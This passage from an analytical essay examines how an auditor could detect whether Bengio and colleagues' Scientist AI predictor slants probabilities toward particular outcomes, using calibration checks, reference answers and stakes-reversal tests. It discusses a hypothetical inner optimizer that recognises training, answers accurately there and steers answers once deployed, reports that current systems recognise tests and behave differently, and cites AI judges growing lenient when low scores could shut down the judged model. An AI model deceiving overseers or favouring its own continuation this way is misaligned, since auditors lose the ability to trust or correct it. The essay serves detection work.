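The same difficulty arises in the geometry from flat directions, which are ways of changing a predictor that barely affect its loss. Lemma B.5 treats all directions alike. If the harm-relevant errors lie along flat directions, a predictor can make large errors there while barely raising its loss, and the paper acknowledges that predictors with such errors can then stop being rare. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, suppose the loss weights squared errors in the 100 harm-relevant dimensions one-sixth as heavily as those in the others. Those 100 dimensions then contain about 5.7% of the squared error on average, and roughly four in five predictors in the band exceed the 5% threshold.

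To prevent this, the design requires training to give safety questions at least a minimum weight, but the paper does not specify that minimum. If the minimum applies to safety questions as a group, the ones that matter for a given harm could still get very little weight.

To test how common dangerous predictors are, Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but they accept that finding none would not prove it. If a tester checked 300 predictors drawn at random from a band and found none dangerous, the true fraction could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. Supporting a figure like 10⁻⁵⁴ this way would take more than 10⁵⁴ predictors. Drawing the sample is also hard, because networks with random weights almost never reach the low losses of trained networks.

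The paper also proposes a check on enrichment. Researchers would choose a harmless stand-in for the dangerous group and compare predictors with similar losses. If the information that guides training, such as the slope of the loss, predicts which ones belong to the stand-in group, training could favour such a group by accident.

### Would training remove an internal optimizer?

The most worrying shared cause would be an inner optimizer, a part of the network that searches for ways to reach some goal. It could make thousands of errors line up without relying on chance. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training would remove it.

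Training arguably removes any tendency to steer, because an answer shifted to influence events is a worse prediction. When the training data are fixed, the shift raises the loss, and gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, weakens whatever caused the shift. Nothing counteracts this, because influencing events does not lower the loss. An optimizer could escape by steering only after training, but it would have to develop through small adjustments, and an early version would sometimes mistake a training question for a real one. Training would penalise the resulting errors long before the optimizer learned to hide reliably. Not steering at all is also easier for a network than steering and concealing it. Many other networks would predict well in training and then do something strange, such as crash, so good training scores are no special reason to expect a hidden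 optimizer.

The opposing argument is that training penalises only errors made during training. An optimizer that recognises training and answers accurately there has the same loss as an honest predictor, so gradient descent does not select against it. General planning ability helps a network predict people and companies, so training would strengthen that ability. The network might start using it to influence events only after it understood its situation well enough to avoid getting caught, so there need not be an early, clumsy attempt at steering for training to penalise.

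Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced current systems recognise tests and behave differently to pass them. This is some evidence that networks can tell when someone is testing them. But those systems learned to imitate people and win approval, which Scientist AI is designed to avoid, so it is much weaker evidence about whether a disinterested predictor would use that ability.

The argument for removal is convincing for questions that training covers, but much weaker for the rest. In theory, the loss covers every question and is zero only at the posterior, but a real training run uses only a sample. Suppose there are a trillion possible questions, an optimizer distorts its answers to 10,000 of them, and training samples a billion at random. The sample would include only about ten of the questions with distorted answers. Correcting those ten answers might also fix the others, or it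 might leave them unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an inner optimizer would need the same coordinated pattern of errors as any other source of harm, so the theorem's bound applies to it even if training doesn't remove it. The predictor's lack of memory also blocks plans that require keeping track of progress, although a fixed rule such as "go low for A" needs no memory. The design also includes a component that writes out the reasoning behind answers, which might reveal goal-directed thinking. Bengio and colleagues concede, however, that an optimizer could produce coherent explanations and still steer the answers that matter for safety.

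The bound applies to an inner optimizer, but it offers little reassurance. An optimizer is a single cause, so the rarity of 10,000 separate accidents is almost no evidence of how often training produces an optimizer. That frequency has to come from C_bad, and the argument for a small C_bad is that any link between danger and the features that guide training would be accidental. The link may not be accidental if planning ability makes a network a better predictor.

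The theorem seems to have drawn no detailed published critique so far. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the earlier proposal on other grounds. It argues that a system that never acts cannot learn what causes what, and that a good answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent. A limit on errors would not prevent the second problem, because the harm would come from a correct answer. The essay also warns that a network trained on human text may learn to play a malicious character, which would be another shared cause of errors. The 2026 design labels human text as claims to be explained to prevent this, but nobody has yet shown that this works in a full-scale system.

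### A starting probability for the tester

The argument gives a tester a prior probability that the predictor's errors favour a particular harmful outcome. But the tester can't use a figure like 10⁻⁵⁴ as the prior, because it holds only if the assumptions about training do. If the tester thinks there is a 10% chance that the assumptions fail, and that one predictor in ten would then have directed errors, the prior is about 1%, and it would still be about 1% if 10⁻⁵⁴ were even smaller.

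The auditor's test on 20 shipments raises a false alarm about 2% of the time and detects a strong distortion about 80% of the time. If the prior probability of a strong distortion is 1%, 100 out of 10,000 predictors would have one, and the test would flag 80 of them along with 198 of the 9,900 others. An alarm would therefore raise the probability of a distortion from 1% to about 29%, and a pass would lower it to about 0.2%.

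With a prior of 10⁻⁵⁴, the same alarm would leave the probability negligible, and the auditor would blame chance or a faulty test. Someone completely certain of the assumptions would have no reason to run the test. For anyone less certain, repeated alarms under careful testing would also be evidence that the assumptions were wrong.

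## Where the correct probabilities come from

To calculate T, the auditor subtracts the correct probability from each answer. For most questions nobody knows the correct probability, so the auditor uses the best available substitute, called a reference answer. A few tests, such as twin questions and reversed stakes, compare two of the predictor's own answers and need no reference, but the other tests are only as reliable as their references.

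References have errors too. If u is the reference's error, the auditor actually measures

answer − reference = error − u

If u is random, it averages out of T but makes T noisier, because the variances of independent quantities add. Suppose the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and the reference's errors have a standard deviation of 4. The measured differences then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points, so the auditor needs five times as many questions to get the same precision as with an error-free reference.

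A reference that leans toward the outcome does more damage. If it shifts its answers by λ (lambda) in the direction that helps A, T estimates δ − λ instead of δ. For a predictor with a distortion of 2 points, that gives:

| Reference | Average T, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct, or wrong at random | 2 |
| Leans 1.5 points toward A | 0.5 |
| Leans 2 points toward A | 0 |
| Leans 1 point toward B | 3 |

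If the reference probabilities lean toward some outcomes, adding questions only makes the wrong result more precise. A second reference from a different source helps somewhat. If T is 1.5 points higher with one reference than with the other, at least one of them must lean by 0.75 points or more. But if the two results agree, both references may still lean by the same amount in the same direction.

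### Small worlds and simulators

The safest way to get the correct probabilities is to use problems small enough to solve exactly, such as the drum of solvent with its two theories about the buyer. Each extra yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of combinations, so the computation grows quickly. Twenty unknowns give about a million combinations, which a laptop can sum almost at once. Sixty give about 10¹⁸, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 36 years.

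A subtler problem with small worlds is that the question has to state every assumption, which makes it look like an exam. If the question doesn't mention that 10% of buyers are fronts for laboratories, the predictor will use whatever figure its own evidence supports, and its answer can differ from the auditor's without being an error.

A simulator can handle larger worlds, because running a world forward is much easier than reasoning backward from evidence. Suppose the auditor simulates 100,000 buyers from the drum example. About 9,000 pay cash, and about 4,500 of those are fronts, so the auditor gets the correct probability of 50% without using Bayes' rule. The auditor can also skip counting buyers with identical evidence and use each buyer's simulated truth as the reference, 1 for a front and 0 for a factory. This works because the average of these values among buyers with the same evidence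 is the posterior, so each value differs from the posterior only by random noise.

This works only if the auditor selects cases by their evidence rather than their outcome. Among shipments that turned out to be harmful, even a correct probability of 11% looks 89 points too low.

Statisticians use the same idea to check software that estimates unknown quantities. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, begin by showing why a single simulated case can mislead. Suppose a quantity has a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its true value is 0, and one equally noisy measurement comes out at 2.1. The correct posterior is centred on 1.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the truth is 1.5 standard deviations away. Faulty code that uses variances of 10 instead of 1 gives the same centre but a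 standard deviation of 2.2. The truth is then only half a standard deviation away, and the faulty code looks better. (The paper gives the standard deviations as 0.5 and 5, which are really the variances, but the point stands.)

Their method, simulation-based calibration, uses many cases. To check a program that estimates suppliers' harm rates, the auditor would:

1. Draw a true harm rate from the prior.
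2. Simulate inspection records for a supplier with that rate.
3. Give the program the records and have it draw nine values from its posterior for the rate.
4. Count how many of the nine are below the true rate.

If the program's posterior is correct, the true rate and the nine draws are ten independent draws from one distribution, so each count from 0 to 9 is equally likely. Over 200 rounds, each count should come up about 20 times, and there is a 99% chance that a given count will come up between about 10 and 32 times. If the program fails the test, the pattern of counts helps to identify the error. High counts come up too often if the program's estimates are too low. Counts at both ends come up too often if its posterior is too narrow, and counts in the middle do if it is too wide.

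When both suppliers share one chart, a distortion that favours A can look like ordinary overconfidence, because its low estimates for A produce too many high counts and its high estimates for B produce too many low ones. Replacing each count c with 9 − c wherever the stakes sign is −1 moves all the directed errors to the low end, while a correct posterior still gives a flat chart. *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures* (2026) reports a well-calibrated network with an almost unnoticeable trend toward overconfidence. Such a trend usually doesn't come from favouring an outcome, but the pooled chart alone can't rule that out.

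Earlier versions of the method also could never catch a program that ignores the data and returns the prior, as Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*. A predictor that put the chance of a front at 10% for every buyer would be right on average, since 10% of buyers are fronts. But it would be 40 points too low for buyers who pay cash and about 4 points too high for everyone else. Modrák and colleagues solve this by ranking quantities that also depend on the data, especially the likelihood. The carrier's auditor could get much of the benefit by checking cash buyers separately.

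Newer methods look for other failures. The basic check tests one quantity at a time, so it can miss a mistake in how two quantities are related. TARP, short for "test of accuracy with random points", checks them together. It draws regions around randomly chosen points and measures whether a region that should contain the true values 80% of the time does so. Another method, included in the software library *GenSBI* (2026), trains a classifier to tell a program's posterior samples from true ones for one particular observation. That would suit an auditor who cares about one kind of shipment, but *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, warns that such local checks can add errors if their network is not fully trained.

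These checks usually take hundreds of simulated data sets. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), analysing that many can be a heavy burden for slow methods but is routine for a trained network, which answers each new case quickly. An auditor who finds a miscalibration may also be able to correct it, and *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) extends the procedure to do this.

*Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) explains that calibration tests cannot show that the simulator misrepresents the world, because they use data from the same simulator as the training set. Posterior predictive checks use real data. The tester draws values from the estimated posterior, simulates new data from them, and checks whether the real observation looks typical of the simulated data. But *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*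 (2026) notes that a failure could mean either bad inference or a bad simulator, and an auditor looking for the predictor's own errors needs to know which.

### Slower and more careful inference

For questions too large to solve exactly, the auditor can spend more computing time than the predictor did. The standard tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves at random among theories and, if it runs long enough, visits each in proportion to its posterior weight. It is far too slow for everyday use. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* cites a project that used a neural network to analyse more than a million data sets, which would have taken years with Markov chain Monte Carlo. An auditor who needs only a few hundred reference probabilities can accept the slower method.

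The main danger is that the search misses an important theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter: however many peaks the climber finds, there may be others. If the search misses the laboratory theory, the reference for the drum of solvent is 2%, and a predictor that correctly returns 11% appears to be 9 percentage points too high. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting their own system from every theory that scientists have already proposed. Doing the same here would prevent some omissions, but it can't supply a theory that nobody has thought of.

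The Scientist AI predictor has a slow mode that could provide reference probabilities with little extra effort. In this mode, the Explainer, which writes out the system's reasoning, proposes several sets of relevant statements, and the system averages the predictor's answers over them. But the same network supplies the probabilities in both modes. If the fast answer is 2 points too low and the slow one is 1.5 points too low, the comparison shows a difference of only half a point. It detects only the part of a distortion that the slow mode removes, and a deliberate distortion might well remain in both modes.

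### Events that have already happened

Real events seem to offer a reference that no model can influence. The carrier opens the crate and records whether it would have done harm. But the difference between an answer and a result has three parts:

answer − result = (answer − posterior) + (posterior − true chance) + (true chance − result)

Only the first part is the predictor's error. The last part is luck, which averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 22 points for an event with a 5% chance. If the predictor's own errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the auditor needs about 120 times as many questions as with perfect references.

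The middle part is the gap between what the evidence supports and what is true. Suppose newspapers are more likely to report an accident when it involves B's goods than when it involves A's, and nothing in the training data shows this. The evidence then supports a 9% risk for B's shipments, although only 7% of them cause harm. For A's shipments, both figures are 7%.

A predictor faithful to its evidence returns 9% for B and 7% for A, with no error. Measured against events, its answers for B are 2 points too high, and T is 1 point in A's favour if the two ship equally often. B loses business unfairly, and the carrier should want to know this, but the newspapers are the cause, not the predictor. A predictor that subtracted 2 points from every estimate for B would match events perfectly, but it would depart from its evidence in B's favour.

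The events also have to be more recent than the training data, or the predictor may already have read about them. When a guardrail blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done. The carrier can open some of the crates it held, but no one can safely run a blocked experiment to see whether it would have released a toxin. The actions that go ahead are a biased sample, because the guardrail is more likely to allow an action when the predictor has understated its risk.

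### Panels of forecasters and models

The auditor could ask other forecasters the same questions and average their answers. Until recently, a panel of skilled people would have been clearly better than any machine. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters at the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of AI bots by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points. This is a statistical tie, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. People still took the top four individual places, but a season earlier they had taken nine of the top ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) concludes that, on another benchmark, machines have likely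 matched people with exceptional forecasting records.

So human answers are no longer clearly more accurate than those of the best machines, but they may still be useful references if people's mistakes differ from the predictor's. Averaging works well when forecasters err independently. If ten forecasters are each typically off by 5 points, their average is typically off by 1.6 points when their errors are independent, but by 4.5 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Adding members can also make a panel worse. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

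The most dangerous references are models trained on the same data as the predictor. A reference that calculated the posterior exactly would be correct even if it shared the predictor's data, but real networks with the same gaps in their training are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Comparing similar networks cannot reveal the errors they share, as Hülskamp and colleagues showed. If both models learned from the same text to favour A, the predictor might favour it by 2 points and the reference by 1.8, so the auditor would measure a distortion of only 0.2 points. Ten such references would agree closely, which could make the auditor more confident in a wrong result.

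Human panels can have this problem too if their members consult those models before answering. The auditor should at least record where each reference came from and test it on small solvable worlds first. If a reference favours A in those worlds, it should not be used to test whether the predictor favours A.

### Questions with more than one correct answer

Some questions have no single correct probability for a reference to approximate, such as those that assume something the evidence rules out. Suppose the training data make it certain that a drum left Montreal on Monday, and someone asks for the chance of harm given that it never left. The formula for that probability then gives zero divided by zero, so the predictor could pick whichever answer helped A.

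Game theorists face the same problem when a player makes a move that had zero probability under the theory. *Inertial Updating* (2023) describes their best-known remedy, a conditional probability system, which supplies beliefs even after such moves and follows Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The auditor could use one as a reference only if the developers had adopted it as the predictor's target. Otherwise it is better to leave these questions out of T.

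When a condition is nearly impossible, the probability of harm given that condition is still unique, but a tiny error in the inputs can change it greatly. If the condition has a probability of 10⁻¹², and the condition and the harm together have a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹³, the probability of harm given the condition is 20%. Overestimating the second figure by just 5 × 10⁻¹³ would raise the result to 70%.

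Self-fulfilling predictions are more troubling because they concern ordinary events. Suppose a predictor publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the figure is below one half, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.05. If it is above one half, they panic and the chance is 0.90. Either 0.05 or 0.90 would therefore be correct once published. Across 100 such banks, there would be about 5 runs if the predictor always published 0.05 and about 90 if it always published 0.90. The error is zero in both cases, so T is also zero.

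Mathematicians call such answers fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that there is only one if people don't react too strongly, meaning that any change in the published figure changes the real chance by at most a fixed fraction of that amount. For example, if the chance of a run were 0.05 plus half the published figure, the only consistent answer would be 0.10. The bank example doesn't meet this condition, because moving the published figure even slightly across one half changes the chance of a run by 85 percentage points.

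There may also be no fixed point, meaning that no published figure would match the chance that results from publishing it. For example, if a low figure made the bank careless and a high one led the government to rescue it, the chance of failure might be 0.90 after a figure below one half and 0.05 after one above it. The Scientist AI design would then give an answer with roughly the smallest mismatch, in this case just under one half, which is wrong by about 40 points.

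### Taking the choice away from the predictor

Bengio and colleagues' main remedy is to have code outside the predictor find the consistent figures and choose between them by an audited rule. The predictor only answers hypothetical questions, such as "How likely is a run if the system publishes 0.30?" Each question has one correct answer, which is 0.05 in this example. Under one permitted rule, the code chooses the figure with the lower predicted probability of harm, so the system would publish 0.05. This still influences depositors, but the people who wrote the rule chose that influence openly.

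This division of work also makes the predictor testable again. A predictor that favoured a run could say that one has a 60% chance of happening if the system publishes any figure below one half. No low figure would then look consistent, which would leave only 0.90 to publish. But the correct answer to each of those hypothetical questions is 0.05, so the predictor would be off by 55 points, and T could detect the error.

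A second remedy is to ask what the probability would be if nobody ever saw the answer. Suppose the chance of a run without any forecast is 0.08. That is the only correct answer to this version of the question, and a predictor cannot make a different answer correct by publishing it. The auditor can therefore use 0.08 as the reference.

Its weakness is that the assumption becomes false once someone reads the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the answer then describes the wrong world. Publishing 0.08 makes the real chance 0.05, a small discrepancy. But if the bank were already weak and the chance without a forecast were 0.55, publishing 0.55 would raise the chance to 0.90. Bengio and colleagues add that the assumption may contradict the training data, which brings back the problem of dividing zero by zero.

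Heitzig proposes reporting a range of probabilities determined entirely by a rule. In a simple version, the rule starts with the probability if no forecast is published, calculates what the probability would be if the system published that figure, and repeats the step with each new figure until it stops changing. The reported range runs from the first figure to the last. For the calm bank, the sequence is 0.08, 0.05, 0.05, so the range is 0.05 to 0.08, provided depositors react to a range of low figures as they would to a single one. For the shaky bank, the range is 0.55 to 0.90.

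The starting point therefore determines which fixed point the range includes. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every fixed point, but for the calm bank it would run from 0.05 to 0.90, which is too wide to be of much use to depositors. A guardrail could still use a range by checking its upper end against the threshold, though it would then block more harmless actions. Whichever rule the developers adopt, it gives the auditor a definite reference. If the rule gives 0.05 and the system publishes 0.90, something has gone wrong, even though publishing 0.90 will make it accurate.

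### From solvable questions to the rest

The auditor has good reference probabilities mainly for questions that are small, artificial or already settled. Passing a test on these questions is evidence about the dangerous ones, which are large, realistic and open, only if the predictor behaves similarly on both kinds.

A network trained on simulated data may give wrong probabilities when the simulator leaves something out. In one experiment in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, a network estimated the mental processes behind people's reaction times. When the data fitted the simulator it had trained on, its answers were very similar to those of slow random sampling. The two methods disagreed considerably when the data included occasional slow responses from people whose minds had wandered, which the simulator left out. The paper adds that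 posteriors from a wrong model can look perfectly legitimate, so such errors may go unnoticed.

That experiment involved ordinary error. A distortion that favours particular outcomes could carry over even less well, because a predictor might distort its answers only when it estimates that someone will act on them. Its answers about an invented supplier in a world of twenty unknowns can't influence anything.

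The auditor can narrow the gap by having the predictor answer 10,000 realistic questions, then drawing 300 of them at random and spending a week of computing on a reference for each. Because the draw happens after the predictor has answered, its answers cannot depend on which questions are checked, so the result applies to all 10,000, within sampling error. It does not apply to questions that a week of computing could not settle, because the auditor would have had to leave those out of the pool.

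The auditor can also increase the difficulty gradually. If T stays near zero in worlds with 10, 20 and 30 unknowns, it is more likely to stay there at 40. If T grows at each step, the auditor has a warning that no single test would have given. But T would also stay near zero in these tests if the distortion appeared only when the stakes were real.

Passing a test on solvable questions is therefore weaker evidence against distortion than passing one on the questions that matter. In the earlier example, passing the 20-shipment test lowered the probability of a strong distortion from 1% to about 0.2%. If only half of distorted predictors would show the distortion on solvable questions, passing a test on those questions would lower it only to about 0.6%.

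## Changing the stakes while keeping the question the same

The slanted predictor's low estimates for A and high ones for B could come from a prejudice, meaning a mistaken association with the suppliers' names, or from a preference for A's success.

The errors alone can't show which explanation is right, because a low estimate for A or a high one for B almost always helps A. Ten thousand more shipments would make the two averages more precise, but both explanations would still fit. The few shipments where these errors don't help A also differ from ordinary shipments in other ways.

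The auditor can separate the two explanations by changing what the answers cause. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use the same idea in *Discovering Agents*, where they define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

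### The procedure

The auditor picks sealed crates that inspectors will open next week whatever the predictor returns. The question is always whether the crate would do harm. The answer also decides who gets a credit for free freight, large enough to affect who wins the market. Under the normal rule, the shipper gets the credit if the estimate is under 30%, and its rival gets it otherwise. Under the reversed rule, the shipper gets the credit if the estimate is 30% or more, and its rival gets it otherwise. The auditor then follows four steps:

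1. Make two copies of the question, with the same wording and the same evidence about the crate.
2. Toss a coin to decide which copy gets the normal rule, and give the other copy the reversed rule.
3. Record the predictor's answer to each copy.
4. Take the answer from the copy where a high estimate helps A, subtract the answer from the copy where a low estimate helps A, and halve the result.

A positive result means the answers moved in A's favour. Each copy has its own credit, so both stated rules are true. The Scientist AI predictor has no memory between questions, so its first answer cannot affect its second. With people, or with a system that remembers, the auditor would give each forecaster only one rule, chosen at random, and compare the group averages.

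Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, ran an experiment of this kind with 145 Oxford students. They all saw the same 12 price charts and predicted a later price of wheat, with a bonus for accuracy. Mayraz randomly assigned them to be "Farmers", whose pay rose with the price, or "Bakers", whose pay fell with it. On a scale from £4,000 to £16,000, the Farmers' predictions were £452 higher on average, with a standard error of £123. Odd habits in reading charts can't explain the gap, because random assignment spreads them evenly across the two groups. The experiment detected wishful thinking. It couldn't detect what the auditor is looking for, which is answers that depend on what they would cause, because the students had no influence over the price.

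### A worked example

Suppose the correct probability is 0.30 for every crate. Three predictors that give identical answers under the normal rule can give quite different ones under the reversed rule:

| Predictor | A, normal | B, normal | A, reversed | B, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice only | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Preference only | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Some of each | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

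To split the errors in the bottom row, write c for the structured part and δ for the directed distortion, as before. A low answer helps A under the normal rule when A is the shipper, and a high one does under the reversed rule. A's two errors are therefore

c − δ = 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05

c + δ = 0.31 − 0.30 = +0.01

Adding the equations gives c = −0.02, and subtracting them gives δ = 0.03. For B the signs of δ change places:

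c + δ = 0.35 − 0.30 = +0.05

c − δ = 0.29 − 0.30 = −0.01

Here the prejudice c is +0.02, and δ is again 0.03. The predictor therefore understates A's risk by 2 points and overstates B's by 2 points under either rule. It also moves every answer 3 points in whichever direction helps A. Under the normal rule alone, the two faults add up and T would be 0.05. Over all four answers, T is 0.03, which reflects only the directed distortion.

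The credits show the same pattern. The predictor in the bottom row gets A the credit all four times, since 0.31 is just above the threshold and 0.29 is just below it. The predictor with only a prejudice gets A both credits under the normal rule but gets B both credits under the reversed rule.

The auditor did not need the correct probability to find δ. For A, δ is half of 0.31 − 0.25, and the correct probability, 0.30, cancels in the subtraction. The auditor can therefore use stakes reversal on large, realistic questions that have no good reference answer. Measuring the prejudice still requires a reference, because A's average answer of 0.28 is an error only if the correct probability is not 0.28.

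Testing both suppliers also keeps side effects of the wording from changing the result. If the reversed rule raised every estimate by 2 points, the predictor in the bottom row would return 0.33 for A and 0.31 for B. The apparent distortion would then be 4 points for A and 2 for B, but the average would still be 3.

The coin toss also provides a consequence shuffle, which is otherwise hard to find in a real market. Swapping heads and tails exchanges the two rules but leaves the crate, its contents and all the past evidence unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore give the same answer under both rules, and the auditor can check this directly. A change from 0.25 to 0.31 would violate invariance.

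### Keeping the correct probability fixed

This assumes that the correct probability is the same under both rules. That assumption can fail if the stakes are evidence about the answer. If the question mentions that a high estimate will bring in the bomb squad, somebody presumably suspects a bomb, so the predictor is right to raise its estimate.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, study this problem in opinion research. Researchers may want to know whether people are less willing to attack a country because it is a democracy. But telling respondents that the country is a democracy also makes them more likely to assume it is in Europe, which could affect their answers too. Only 14% of the scenario-based experiments that Dafoe and colleagues reviewed were written with any awareness of the problem. An auditor has even more reason to worry than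 a pollster, because a predictor that approximates the Bayesian posterior well should update on every such hint.

Suppose the evidence suggests that carriers use the reversed rule mainly with suppliers they distrust. The correct probability might then be 0.28 under the normal rule and 0.32 under the reversed one. A perfect predictor would appear to be distorted by 2 points in A's favour for A and by 2 points against A for B, so the average distortion would be zero. The apparent distortions would not cancel if the evidence hinted at this for only one of the suppliers.

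Dafoe and colleagues recommend looking for such hints with placebo tests, which are questions about background facts that the change should not affect. The carrier's auditor could ask, under each rule, how many accidents the supplier had last year. The best facts to ask about are those that matter for the main question and that the rule might hint at. If the answers differ between rules, the rule is giving the predictor evidence about those facts.

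Dafoe and colleagues also tried three remedies. Asking readers to consider the scenario in the abstract did not work. Spelling out background details helped only with those details and others closely related to them. Telling readers that chance had determined the attribute tended to help with all the background facts, although it raised other problems. A pollster has to invent a story in which a country became a democracy by accident, but the auditor can truthfully say that a coin toss chose the rule.

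Answers that alter the event they predict, as self-fulfilling forecasts do, also threaten the test. Suppose a low estimate led to rough handling of the crate under one rule and careful handling under the other. The same estimate would then be followed by different amounts of harm, so even a perfect predictor might well answer differently under the two rules. The auditor can avoid this by asking about something already settled, such as what the crate contains, or by choosing stakes that can't affect the crate, such as the freight credit.

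### Interventions

Causal models have a notation for both precautions. P(harm | figure = low) is the probability of harm among crates that received a low figure. P(harm | do(figure = low)) is the probability of harm if someone sets the figure to low, whatever the crate is like.

The risk given an observed low figure can differ a lot from the risk given do(figure = low). Suppose half the crates are stable, with a 10% risk, and half are volatile, with a 50% risk. The carrier's usual system gives a low figure to 90% of the stable crates and 10% of the volatile ones. Among crates with a low figure, nine in ten are stable, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 14%. If a clerk instead writes a low figure on every crate, the figure is no longer evidence about the contents, so the risk given do(figure = low) is the average for all crates, 30%.

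For stakes reversal, the auditor wants the predictor to estimate

P(harm | crate, do(rule = normal), do(handling = standard))

and the same expression with the reversed rule. Setting the rule by intervention prevents it from serving as evidence, and setting the handling prevents the answer from affecting the crate. The correct probability is then the same in both cases. Setting the published figure as well would go too far. If the system is going to publish 0.30 whatever the predictor returns, the answer no longer decides who gets the credit, so there are no stakes left to reverse.

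The notation helps only if the predictor interprets it correctly. Bengio and colleagues require training to cover questions with do-statements. They suggest creating toy situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to the training data. In their design, a do-statement about a released answer may change estimates of the future but never of the past. This gives the auditor another placebo test, because if do(rule = reversed) changes the predictor's estimate of last year's accidents, the predictor is treating the intervention as evidence.

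### Whether the predictor accepts the rule

A system can respond to a change only if it has the relevant information. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability. The ground is icy, so the mouse slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. Going right finds the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so the mouse goes right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left with 90% probability, a mouse that knows this will switch, but one that doesn't will keep going right, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it had no interest in cheese.

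The same mistake is easy to make with a predictor. Suppose the one with some of each fault ignores the reversed rule and answers as if low estimates still helped the shipper. It returns 0.25 for A and 0.35 for B both times. The arithmetic then gives δ = 0 and attributes the whole 5-point error to prejudice.

The test underestimates the distortion when the predictor only partly believes that the reversed rule is in force. If the predictor gives that rule a probability of b, assumes the normal rule otherwise, and shifts its answers in proportion to the expected stakes, the measured distortion is b × δ. With b at 75%, the reversed rule moves A's answer only to 0.295, and a distortion of 3 points is measured as 2.25 points.

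The auditor can make the rule easier to accept by paying the credits and including records of past payments in the evidence. It also helps to ask the predictor how likely A is to get the credit if the estimate is 0.25. The answer should be near 1 under the normal rule and near 0 under the reversed rule when A is the shipper. Correct answers show only that the predictor can apply the rule when asked about it. Whatever part of the network produces the distortion may not use that information.

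A distortion can also be a fixed habit. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat connected to a heater, where someone has altered the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent by their definition. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the alteration. Similarly, most systems trained by reward would behave differently only after retraining in a changed environment.

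A predictor might likewise have learned to give estimates that are too low for A because training rewarded it when A's goods got through. If it then did so under every rule, stakes reversal would classify the error as structured. That correctly describes how the finished predictor responds, but A would still win the market. Tracing the error to its origin would require training a second predictor with the stakes reversed from the start. Under consequence-invariant training, as in the Scientist AI design, the two predictors should differ only by chance.

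### Simpler changes to the question

Removing all mention of consequences is easier than changing them, but it doesn't remove the stakes from the predictor's other evidence. If the predictor knows that carriers hold risky goods, it may assume the normal rule and return the same 0.25 and 0.35. If the answers do change, the mere mention of stakes could be the cause. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges mostly became more lenient both when low scores could get the judged model shut down and when high scores could get it used more widely. Leniency helped the judged model in both cases, so the comparison cannot separate favouritism from a general softening whenever stakes are mentioned. A version in which low scores led to wider use could separate the two.

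Swapping names is better at exposing unequal treatment. The auditor describes the same crate once as A's and once as B's. Under the normal rule, all three predictors in the table would have a gap of 10 points, so the swap can't distinguish prejudice from preference. The gap also may not be an error, since a supplier's name is evidence if one supplier has a worse record. Swapping names under both rules solves the first problem and amounts to the full test with a single crate.

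Paraphrases measure how much the answers depend on wording alone. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how pressure in a prompt affects small language models, suggests that the dependence can be large. It compared a standard way of applying pressure with 12 new wordings, which two authors wrote and fixed before seeing any responses. On average, the new wordings lowered the rate at which answers collapsed by 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. For one model, the collapse rate under individual wordings ranged from 22 points below the standard wording's rate to 8 points above it. An auditor who used a single wording of each rule could easily mistake the effect of that wording for a distortion, or miss a distortion that other wordings would reveal. Several people should therefore write versions of the rules before anyone sees an answer.

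A predictor that returned 0.30 for every crate would pass any test that checks only whether answers stay the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires an AI judge's verdict to stay the same after an edit that preserves what the judge is supposed to measure, and to change after a minimal edit that alters it. The carrier's auditor could rewrite "a sealed drum" as "a drum with its lid sealed" and expect no change, then replace "sealed" with "leaking" and expect a higher estimate.

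### Noise in the network's activations

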